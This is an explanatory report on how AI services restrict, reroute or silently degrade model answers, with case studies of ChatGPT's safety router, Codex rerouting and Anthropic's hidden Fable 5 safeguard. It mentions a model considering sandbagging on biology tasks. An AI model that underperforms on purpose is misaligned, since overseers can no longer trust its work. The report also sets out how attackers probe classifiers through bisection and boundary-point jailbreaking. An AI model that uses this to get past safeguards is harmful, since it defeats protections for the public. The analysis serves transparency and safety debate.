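# Replacing visible safety restrictions in AI systems with less visible ones

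## Where restrictions sit in a deployed AI system and who can see them

A safety restriction is a limit that a developer sets on what people can get from an AI system. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants and coding tools, restrict help with biological weapons, malicious software and other subjects that change over time. The most familiar restriction is the refusal, in which the model openly declines a request. Users can easily miss other restrictions, such as when the service leaves something out of an answer, passes the question to a weaker model, or deliberately makes the answer worse.

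A restriction is visible if the system notifies the user when it affects their request, and hidden if the system doesn't, even if the developer has documented the restriction. Anyone judging a change from one kind to the other first needs to know where in the system the restriction sits.

### The model and the service around it

The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that turn incoming text into a reply. Training sets their values. The model's underlying capability is what the weights can do when no restriction applies. Most users never access the weights directly, but use a service made up of the accounts, standing instructions, filters and backup models that the developer runs around the weights.

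Two services can share one set of weights but have different filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes such a pair (a system card is the document a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards). Fable 5 is open to the public and has filters on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant filters lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successors it released in September, describes the same arrangement.

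The gap between the two services can be wide. In one test, Anthropic gave its models known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked for a working attack. Mythos 5, with safeguards off, produced one in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, succeeded in 8.8%. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but routes suspicious security requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic estimates that it performs nearly at the level of Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Anthropic inferred this from how consistently the filters fired in testing; the card gives no separate security scores for Fable 5.

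### The path of a request

The order below is a simplification, since real services check at several points and sometimes at once.

Account-level restrictions determine which models can answer a user's requests, without changing the models themselves. A trusted access programme gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. In the scheme described in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, each approval covers a particular person or service, project, model and product, so knowing the model's name is not enough to reach it. OpenAI also warns in its help pages that a series of risky-looking requests can trigger temporary extra checks on everything the account sends to certain models, including requests unrelated to security or biology.

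The service then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation and that people using a chat app do not normally see. A system prompt can restrict the model or correct a problem in its replies. When tests of the Mythos 5 weights found worse replies to people talking about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat site. A company that uses the same weights through the API, which lets outside software send requests to the model, has to write its own instructions. A system prompt therefore changes what users can get from one product without changing the weights.

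The input classifier comes next. A classifier is a separate program that labels a request or reply as belonging to a restricted category, and an input classifier checks what goes into the model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover files, stored memory and web search results as well as the latest message, so words the user never typed can trigger a block. For security requests, Anthropic uses two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text), screens all traffic. A second language model then checks whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether the service blocks the conversation.

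Classifiers can miss harmful requests or flag harmless ones. The second kind of error is called a false positive, and some developers deliberately accept many of them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and that its classifier keeps a safety margin by blocking some content that is very likely benign. In Anthropic's own testing, a retrained classifier cut biology-related model switches by about 85%. An input classifier changes only what users can access, so updating it restored access to a great deal of content.

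The model itself may also decline. After learning from a huge body of text, it is trained further on how to behave, which includes learning to refuse, so this restriction does sit in the weights. From outside, a trained refusal can look just like a classifier block. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) point out in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic's API reports both as a refusal, with a category label showing which classifier acted. Anthropic seems to assume that trained refusals barely reduce what the model *can* do. For much of its weapons testing, it used a "helpful-only" version without the harmlessness safeguards. It expected this version's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to those of the finished Mythos 5, but did not compare the two directly.

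A developer can also interfere with the model while it runs. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that the service adds to the model's activations to push its output towards or away from some trait. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a service can attach for some requests and not for others. Both methods change what the model can do on a given request, while the original weights keep their full capability. Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, preserves a passage from the first version of the Fable 5 card in which Anthropic listed these two methods and modified prompts as safeguards on requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user", but made them visible within days.

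An output classifier checks the reply as the model produces it and can cut it off partway through. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company's API has done this since the Claude 4 models. In long tasks, a block of any kind can come late. When Anthropic set its model to attack 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the Fable 5 safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns.

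Finally, the service either blocks a flagged request or uses a fallback, which means handing the request to another, usually less capable, model. The choice varies by subject, even within one product. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a switch to an older model for offensive security work and a block for attempts to copy out the model's private reasoning. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically, whereas its API blocks the request unless the developer has asked for a fallback. Both options limit what the user can get without changing the first model's weights.

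The notice that accompanies a restriction, such as a label, an error code or OpenAI's "This content can't be shown", affects only what the user is told. In the API, the marker goes to the developer's software, and the user sees it only if the developer passes it on. When Fable 5 launched, Bricken and colleagues used the word "invisible" for one kind of API switch to a weaker model, made before any streamed text had reached the customer. Anthropic's more recent *Refusals and fallback* describes a marker at that point. Later turns of the same conversation may still go straight to the weaker model for about an hour with no marker in the text, so the developer has to check the model's name and the usage record to find out.

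### Removing, blocking and hiding

Removing a capability means changing the model's weights so that no setting of the service can restore it. Unlearning, which is training meant to delete particular knowledge from a finished model, aims to do this. A capability can also be weak from the start. Anthropic says it did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5 for security work and rates it significantly less capable there than Mythos 5, so removing Sonnet 5's filters would not make it as capable as Mythos 5 at that work.

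Blocking leaves the capability in the model and puts a safeguard between it and the user, and that safeguard can fail. Within a few hours of testing Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a jailbreak (an input that gets past the safeguards) for single questions about attacking software. After roughly two more days, its testers could sometimes get several steps of an attack from the model, but not reliably a whole attack. The institute called these results interim. Anyone who steals the model's weights also gets the capability without the filters. Anthropic concedes that a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unfiltered biological capabilities of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights.

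Hiding a capability means blocking it so that the user mistakes the block for inability. The plainest case is silent degradation, where the developer deliberately makes a model's reply worse without telling the user. Sandbagging looks the same from the outside, but the model itself deliberately performs below its ability while appearing to try. Anthropic saw traces of something similar in the helpful-only version of its model, which considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of its biology tasks. The company judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. A tester who sees only a bad answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, the developer has degraded the reply, or the model is holding back.

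### Three separate disclosures

A service can disclose that a restriction exists, that it was just applied to the current request, and why. It can make any one of these disclosures without the others, but people who ask whether a developer was "transparent" about a restriction often treat them as one.

OpenAI announced in *Cyber Safety* that it would reroute high-risk security traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the older GPT-5.2. At that point, only a test version of its command-line tool told users when this happened, and the other programs were to follow within days. API customers could find the name of the responding model in their request logs. Anthropic's API does tell customers when a request is refused, but the category and explanation can both be blank, so the customer doesn't learn why. Anthropic describes the blank as a normal and permanent value for refusals that fit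 no named category.

| Case | Rule published | User told when it acts | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rerouting, in programs still without the notice | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's refusal with a blank category | No specific rule | Yes | No |
| Invented case: support staff later blame "security risk" for past poor replies, without saying which | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's refusal with a category and an explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

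Even a full set of disclosures may contain little detail. A message like "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm" gives a reason but does little to help a security engineer work out which part of a long file caused the refusal.

### One question under five treatments

Suppose the maintainer of a free software library pastes a crash report into an AI system and asks whether an attacker could use the flaw behind the crash to take over a machine, and how to check. The maintainer needs the answer to decide how urgent the repair is, but an attacker would ask the same question in the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the same point with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which can precede a responsible repair or a break-in.

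When the system refuses, the maintainer knows he isn't getting help, so he can reword the question, apply for trusted access or ask a colleague. The attacker also sees the refusal and can start looking for wording that works.

A partial answer gives the safe part of what the user asked for and leaves out the rest. OpenAI calls its version a safe completion. If the user asks about a software crash, the reply might explain the type of error, say that it looks serious and show how to fix it, but omit the steps that turn the crash into an attack. The restriction is hidden unless the reply mentions the omission, even if every sentence in the reply is true.

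With an announced fallback, the maintainer can see that a weaker model answered, so he knows how far to trust the answer, which may be worse. Anthropic's apps show a notice and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Users can also turn off automatic switching in the settings.

Without the label, the same answer becomes an unannounced switch. The weaker model has still made a genuine attempt, but the maintainer believes a stronger one examined his crash and gives the verdict more weight than it deserves. ChatGPT's router, which picks a model for each message, can also leave a user unaware that a weaker model answered. OpenAI says that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", but that promise applies only to a single retry button.

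Silent degradation goes further, because the model he chose still answers, but with a steering vector or an altered prompt meant to make the answer less useful. The reply may look complete, so he has no particular reason to seek a second opinion. If it wrongly suggests that the crash is harmless, he may leave the flaw open. The attacker may also waste days on bad advice. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes one critic, Lambert, who says a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned".

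That last possibility is a real argument for hiding a restriction. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) records Anthropic's case for its hidden safeguard, which was that people can probe a visible one, so it takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and ship sooner with few false positives. But the attacker may take his question to another company's model. This is called displacement, the movement of a harm to another place, tool or form after a restriction is applied. In February 2026, OpenAI expected that many models with security skills, including ones whose weights anyone can download, would soon be widely available. The maintainer's unrepaired flaw, moreover, is not counted in anyone's statistics. Both companies ask users to report wrongly flagged requests, but users can't report a restriction they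 don't know about, so complaints can fall while the number of mistakes stays the same. For any such change, the reader has to judge whether the less visible restriction lowers the harm, moves it somewhere else, or only makes it harder to see.

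## Finding out what was changed: three cases from 2025 and 2026

To judge a change like this, people need to know what the developer changed, but the facts are usually scattered. Developers write launch announcements for customers and the press, system cards for specialists, help pages for people who have run into a problem, and technical documentation for programmers. A restriction may appear in only one of these. In all three cases below, the developer had published something about the restriction, but not always where users would look or in terms that let them recognise it when it took effect.

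### Comparing the documents

The first step is to save dated copies of release notes and system cards, because developers overwrite them. OpenAI adds new entries to the top of a single page, *Model Release Notes*, which has "Updated: 2 days ago" under its title. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 still has June 9, 2026 on its cover, although Anthropic changed the text on June 11 and June 25, so "the June 9 card" could mean any of three versions. When the developer no longer offers the old text, the next best source is quotations from the time, preferably matching ones from two people who quoted it independently.

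For each document, an investigator can then write down the answers to the same few questions:

1. Which models and which apps does the restriction cover?
2. What subjects or behaviour set it off?
3. Does the service block the request, pass it to another model, or alter the reply?
4. What does the user see at that moment, in the app and through the API?
5. How often does the developer expect the restriction to act, and where does the figure come from?

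The questions these documents leave unanswered matter as much as the ones they answer. For example, if the announcement promises a notice for three subjects and the system card covers four, the fourth needs to be checked more closely.

Users' reports vary widely in their value as evidence. A label under a reply, or a model name in a log, is fairly good evidence of a switch between models. A user's impression that replies have got worse is weak evidence, because quality changes for many reasons. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that works through a problem before answering, spent thinking at two of its settings. The same update mistakenly reduced the time for the "Extended" setting, which is meant for questions that need more depth, and OpenAI didn't restore it until February 4. Users who noticed less thorough answers in those weeks may well have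 been right, but they would have been wrong to blame a safety restriction.

Even a clear record of a switch may not show the reason for it. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a subscriber described exporting a conversation's data and finding that the field for the default model and the field for the model that answered held different names on every message. If the export is genuine, another model was answering, but the export doesn't show whether OpenAI was applying a safety rule, saving capacity or running a test. OpenAI does switch models for reasons other than safety. In March 2026, it began giving paying users a smaller model once they reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

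### ChatGPT, September 2025

ChatGPT's router arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would "soon" start sending some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. The only example was a conversation with signs of "acute distress". In OpenAI's testing, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate. OpenAI therefore did not present this as a switch to a weaker model, but users would lose their choice of model in those conversations. In the post, OpenAI gave no start date or fuller list of triggers, and did not say whether ChatGPT would tell users about a switch.

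In late September, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model to which many users had grown attached, began complaining that a different model was answering them. A thread on X reported the switching on September 27. The next day, a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), published a longer account, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, based on 48 exchanges with ChatGPT and the accompanying technical data, and put the raw data online. In some exchanges, the data listed the responding model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name OpenAI had not documented, and showed that an "auto-switcher" had chosen it.

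Several of the messages that led to a switch look harmless. In one, the tester made a pleased remark to "Nexus", the tester's name for ChatGPT, and in another asked how Nexus's view differed from the language model's. When Lex compared two instructions, "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model.

Lex took this pair as proof that personal language triggers the router. One pair isn't enough to prove this, since the messages differ in several words and may have followed different exchanges. All the tests also seem to reflect one person's way of talking to ChatGPT, and the analysis doesn't include how often ordinary messages get switched. The model names in the data are stronger evidence for a narrower finding, that OpenAI's router was moving messages that showed no sign of distress. The Decoder reported that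 other users had got similar results. Some had also spotted another model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to receive messages that might be asking for something illegal.

Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, answered on September 28 in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025). He wrote that OpenAI had started testing a "safety routing system" that might switch models mid-chat when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system routed each message separately, and any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked".

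Turley referred to what OpenAI had already published, but his wording covers far more conversations than the example OpenAI gave on September 2. Lex called the two statements inconsistent, which is slightly too strong, because OpenAI had mentioned acute distress only as an example. Still, few readers of the earlier post would have expected a compliment to Nexus to count as a sensitive conversation.

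The offer to name the model "when asked" helps only a user who already suspects a switch. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* had shown that holding the cursor over the "Regenerate" button brought up the name of the model used, but it is not clear that this worked for safety switches, and users would still have had to think to check. One subscriber, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater", meaning a control that is only there for show.

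OpenAI changed the arrangement within days. In a release note on October 3, it said it had trained GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to handle signs of distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. Sensitive messages would now go to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT. OpenAI repeated that ChatGPT would name the model when asked. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), a short overview OpenAI published the same month, omits that sentence but otherwise describes the router in almost the same words. A parent or official who read only the overview would learn that OpenAI moves messages between models, but not how a user could find out which model was answering.

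OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, reports that the October 3 update cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. That figure measures the improvement to ChatGPT's default model, not the effect of routing messages away from GPT-4o. Measuring the router's effect would require comparing the two models on the same messages.

At some point OpenAI also put a notice on the reply itself. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes a line reading "GPT‑5 was used to respond to this message" while the menu still showed GPT-4o. The release notes for September and October 2025 don't mention this label, so they don't show when it arrived or whether every user got it. A label like this discloses a switch but not the reason for it, and the user who complained asked OpenAI what had triggered it. They suspected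 either a substitution or a labelling error.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. In that day's release note, OpenAI mentioned a speed gain of about 25% and new benchmark highs but said nothing about security requests. The rule that sent high-risk security traffic to GPT-5.2 was on the Cyber Safety page, so a programmer who read only the release notes would not have known about it.

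That page is also the best source on when OpenAI began notifying people. The notice appeared first in a test version of the command-line tool, and the other programs were to follow within days. For a while, then, someone's chance of finding out depended on which program they used, although the model and the rule were the same in all of them. The release notes for February and March don't mention the notice reaching the other programs, so they don't confirm that the plan was carried out. The version history of each program would be the place to check.

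Users who were wrongly flagged could report it to OpenAI or apply for trusted access, but both remedies mainly help people who have seen a notice. If a program showed no notice and GPT-5.2 gave a weak answer, the programmer would probably have blamed GPT-5.3-Codex. The effects of a flag on a whole account are even harder to trace, because OpenAI's temporary extra checks can then affect work unrelated to security.

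### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The launch post listed three areas that its new classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). According to the main passage, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Opus 4.8 would answer such requests instead of Fable 5, and "users will be informed whenever this occurs". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same areas on launch day.

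The system card described safeguards for a fourth area, "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models. Section 1.5, on page 13 of 319, gave as examples pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a new model's first and longest stage of training), the infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and the design of specialised chips. Anthropic would silently degrade Fable 5's answers to these requests, using altered prompts, steering vectors or extra weights. About a day later, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the system card with the launch post and found that the launch post did not mention the fourth area.

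Anthropic has since replaced the original section, but Interconnects and Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, both copied long passages from it, and the copies match word for word where they overlap. In these passages, Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular about helping other developers build powerful systems without matching safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical safeguard would also stop people willing to ignore the terms.

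The launch post was more incomplete than false, but the card gives reason to doubt one of its claims. Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model's performance was "effectively the same" as Mythos 5's. A session in which the hidden safeguard acted would also have involved no fallback, so Anthropic would have counted it among the 95% even though the user was getting deliberately weaker help.

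Willison's copy includes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic didn't specify what it meant by traffic, but if it meant requests, that is about three in every 10,000. The effect on a particular organisation could still have been large. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average amount, the safeguard would have acted on about 30% of what they sent. This is only an illustration, because companies that train AI models probably send much more than average, which would lower the share. The estimate doesn't cover how often the safeguard would act wrongly.

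The hidden safeguard applied to people who wanted engineering help with training a model. It was separate from Anthropic's measures against distillation, which means collecting Claude's answers, on any subject, as training material. The two are easy to confuse because both were aimed at people building rival models. In the card, Anthropic named "distillation attempts", cybersecurity and biology as cases in which the user would see what had happened, and contrasted the hidden safeguard with all three.

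Some press reports also described the mechanism wrongly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 would quietly reroute requests to a lesser model. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described a default to a less capable model. But Anthropic had written in the original card that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Anyone looking for evidence of a switch may find another model's name in a log, but they would find no such trace of a worse reply from the same model.

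*Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists building cutting-edge AI among the subjects for which users receive a message. This matches Anthropic's later revision of the card, but not the launch-day version.

### The backlash and the reversal

Criticism began within hours, much of it about the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes Interconnects, complained that his access had been "rug pulled in an under the table fashion". He accepted the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic had not also used a classifier for AI research. Willison disliked a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. He believed Anthropic had never announced silent interventions before.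 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). He thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly.

Other critics would have objected to an open restriction too. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else's. He argued that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined an Alzheimer's researcher finding that the model became "a bit dumb" at the AI part of the work.

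*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes asking many friends in AI safety research whether their own projects would set off the safeguard. Almost none could tell, which made them very reluctant to use Fable 5. If this was common, the safeguard also affected people whose requests it never touched, and Anthropic's 0.03% figure would not include them.

Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after the launch. Understanding AI reported that Anthropic announced the reversal late that evening, but Goldman's Fortune article, which includes Anthropic's statement, has a publication time of 1:43 p.m. Fortune may have added the statement later without changing the time.

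"We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. Anthropic's developer account said on X that the new version would hand flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as the cybersecurity and biology safeguards did. Anthropic also promised, in a line Willison quotes, "You will see this every time it happens." The change was to start that week. API customers who had set up automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers would start receiving the reason for each fallback a few days later.

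This answered the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert credited the company for acting fast but said it had not fully repaired the broken trust. Howard's objection still applied, since Anthropic could use the full model for the work it was restricting for others.

The visible version also had a drawback, as Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One commenter on the LessWrong post soon reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, which doesn't seem like building a frontier model. The commenter thought the model's work was good and would not have detected the switch without the notice. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that even an expert may fail to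 recognize a weaker model from its answers.

Users can at least report mistakes they can see. On the Wednesday after the launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and saw a notice that he had been switched to the weaker model. By the time he published his article, the same question got a normal answer. Because he had seen the notice, he could describe the mistake, and readers could try the question themselves.

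Anthropic added a reason for the safeguard during the reversal. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez in a statement that the United States and its allies had an edge in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards kept foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode it. The surviving passages of the original section contain no such argument. They mention chip design only as an example of restricted work, and the reasons they give are the pace of AI development and the lack of safeguards elsewhere. Both sets of reasons may be sincere, but they would justify different restrictions, because a rule against helping foreign chip designers need not apply to an American university.

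### What the changelog records

Anthropic published its revised card on June 11. According to the changelog at the front, the company had updated both the behaviour of the frontier-development safeguards and the text about them. Section 1.5 now described "a safeguard that triggers fallback to an Opus model". The changelog doesn't mention that the earlier safeguard was hidden from users. A reader starting with the changelog would learn that Anthropic had changed a safeguard, but would need Willison's or Lambert's copy of the old text to see why the change mattered.

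The new section 1.5 lists frontier development alongside cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It replaces the estimate of 0.03% of traffic with a more general assurance that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". A new estimate would have been useful, because Anthropic had just told the press to expect more false positives.

The end of the section also changed. A copy of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* on another site preserves the original last line, in which Anthropic promised to keep improving the precision of its detection. In the revised card, Anthropic adds that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner. On X, Anthropic had explained the hidden safeguard in nearly the opposite way, saying that robustness takes time and that hiding the safeguard had let it ship quickly. The two statements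 may refer to different classifiers, but Anthropic does not distinguish between them in the revised section.

Anthropic made two smaller edits to the part of the card on alignment risk, the danger that a model might pursue aims its developer did not intend. It deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier safeguards, which had been in a section on whether Anthropic's models might undermine research at other AI developers. It also removed the word "further" to make clear that these safeguards no longer differed in kind from the others.

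Anthropic did keep one discussion of the original version. The title of Section 7.6, in the chapter on whether the model might have interests of its own, still refers to welfare concerns about "the initial version of our competitive use safeguards". Readers might not think to look there for the history of a product restriction, which is a good reason to search the whole of a revised document for traces of the old one.

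Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a measurement of the degradation. The hidden version was in use for a few days at most. A tester would have needed to know which requests triggered it and to compare the replies with those of the unrestricted model, which only Anthropic and a few partners had. The critics relied on the wording of the card, and none of those quoted here showed that the safeguard had made a particular reply worse. Even a bad reply would have been hard to interpret. Earlier in the year, as Goldman notes, developers had complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it perform worse.

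Later commentary also relies on the card. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research group Forethought, describes the episode as deliberately triggered "sandbagging", although the developer, not the model, decided that the answers would be worse. Forethought concludes that companies should make guarantees about how they run their models as well as how they train them. Anthropic's own statement of what it had built is enough to support that argument, but showing how much the safeguard harmed anyone's research would require measurements.

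### The three cases side by side

The table applies the three disclosures to each case, with separate rows for Fable 5 before and after the reversal.

| Case | Rule published | User told when it acts | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Partly: a blog post gave "acute distress" as its only example | Only on asking; a label appeared on some replies, date uncertain | Only in general statements, not with the reply |
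| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes, on the Cyber Safety page; not in the release note | At first only in a test version of the command-line tool | Not in programs without the notice |
| Fable 5, frontier development, at launch | Yes, in the system card; not in the launch post | No | Only in the system card |
| Fable 5, frontier development, after the reversal | Yes | Yes | Promised for the API; the apps name the model that answered |

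The notice people get on current models depends on how they access them. Anthropic's apps display a notice when a switch happens, while its API returns a refusal with a category that can be blank. For Fable 5, Anthropic also describes some other Claude interfaces where the switch is automatic, customers can't turn it off, and the service records an event for each switch.

OpenAI has no single arrangement either. It announces when it withholds content, but for ChatGPT's handling of sensitive conversations, the latest statement about notices in the release notes is from October 2025, that ChatGPT names the model when asked. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. The title alone doesn't establish that OpenAI must tell users about a switch between models, because the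 router is part of the service around the model.

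## Deciding whether users should see a restriction

In one week of June 2026, Anthropic ran its restriction on frontier AI development first in a hidden form and then in a visible one. Both forms had the same aim, so the case helps to separate objections to hiding the restriction from objections to restricting this work at all.

### Anthropic's reasons for hiding it

In the statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic gave three reasons for hiding a safeguard: people can probe a visible one, and a hidden one can be narrower and ship sooner. The claims about narrowness and speed depend on the claim about probing.

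When blocks are visible, an attacker can see whether each attempt was blocked and use the results to work out what triggers the classifier. Suppose one line in a file of 1,024 lines sets it off. The attacker sends half the file, sees whether the service blocks it, and repeats the test on whichever half contains the line. After ten requests he has found the line and can start rewording it. Real classifiers react to combinations of words, which makes the search harder, but automated attacks exploit the same signal. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps adjusting a prompt according to whether the classifier flagged the last version. It can find universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests, against Anthropic's classifiers.

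If the restriction is hidden, the attacker always gets an answer and has to work out whether it is worse than it should be, which is much harder to automate. One commenter on the post expected a state-backed group to learn the pattern within hours and then treat a degraded answer like a refusal. Another doubted this, because someone who had never seen the model's best work on AI research would have nothing to compare the answer with. Neither had tested it. An attacker can still check whether training code runs faster, and can put the same question to Opus 4.8. Hiding a restriction therefore probably makes probing slower and more expensive, but doesn't prevent it.

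Hiding a restriction also takes useful information away from honest users. When the restriction is visible, an engineer whose long file triggers a false positive can find the line responsible by repeatedly halving the file and resubmitting it, the same way an attacker would. Developers can also discourage probing without hiding the restriction. For example, OpenAI's temporary extra checks on accounts that send a series of risky-looking requests could catch someone submitting ten versions of the same flagged file, although an attacker with many accounts could spread the requests across them.

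The argument that a hidden restriction can be narrower is sound in principle. A developer needs a safety margin around the dangerous material if attackers can find the edge of a classifier, and some harmless requests will fall inside that margin. The margin can be thinner if the edge is hard to find. Anthropic's warning that the visible version might produce more false positives fits this account. But Anthropic hasn't published a false-positive rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much precision it gained by hiding the first version.

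Anthropic announced a visible replacement within two days of the launch and planned to introduce it that week, so a visible safeguard can't have been very far off. A visible safeguard as precise as the hidden one may have been further away. At launch, Anthropic could have used a precise hidden safeguard, used a less precise visible one, or waited.

### Why the other safeguards were visible

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises an objection in a footnote. If hiding a safeguard makes it more robust, why not hide the ones for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous? For example, Fable 5 could pretend to search a service for vulnerabilities and report only trivial ones, and an attacker would struggle to tell this from an honest failure.

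Anthropic may have hidden the restriction on AI development as a stopgap because it was new, whereas it had already used classifiers against harmful chemical and biological requests on all its recent frontier models. But the original section 1.5 included only a promise of more precise detection, and no plan to make the safeguard visible later.

False reassurance does more damage in some subjects than in others. Many people who ask about vulnerabilities are defending software that others rely on, so a wrong answer can endanger many people. Someone who gets poor help with a training pipeline mostly loses time and money. In biology, the developer may want to withhold dangerous information entirely, and a weakened answer could still contain some of it.

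That is a reasonable defence of treating the subjects differently, but it justifies hiding a restriction only where a bad answer does limited damage. Some AI safety research also involves training models. If a hidden restriction spoils a result in such research and others rely on the result, the damage may spread well beyond the person who asked.

### What users lose

Users who don't know about a false positive can't report it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* credits much of Anthropic's past progress on needless refusals to complaints from unhappy users. Anthropic could review flagged requests itself, and a narrow restriction might flag few enough to read them all. But a reviewer sees only the text of the request and may know little about the project behind it. For example, a university group and a rival company could ask for help with the same training code in nearly the same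 words.

Hidden restrictions can also corrupt research. Suppose a researcher asks the model to write code for two training methods and compares the results. If the description of one method triggers the restriction, that method gets worse code and may lose the comparison. Asking again might not help, because the same words would trigger the restriction again. Careful researchers check the code anyway, since models make ordinary mistakes, but people use these tools partly to save themselves that work. With a hidden restriction, they would have no warning about which code needed extra checking.

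Some critics feared that the model might plant bugs on purpose. Anthropic had said only that it would limit the model's effectiveness, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* calls active sabotage an "uncharitable interpretation". But a user who receives a broken script can't tell whether the model planted the bug or was just made less effective.

The safety researchers who were reluctant to use Fable 5 had a related problem. Much of their work, such as training models to behave safely or studying their internal workings, is close to frontier development. Anthropic's consumer terms did little to clarify which work was restricted, because they ban using Claude to build competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence". If Anthropic's estimate that the restriction affected 0.03% of traffic was right, most of these researchers could have used the model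 without trouble, but they had no way to find out. If the restriction had been visible, they could have learned whether it affected their work by trying the model for an afternoon.

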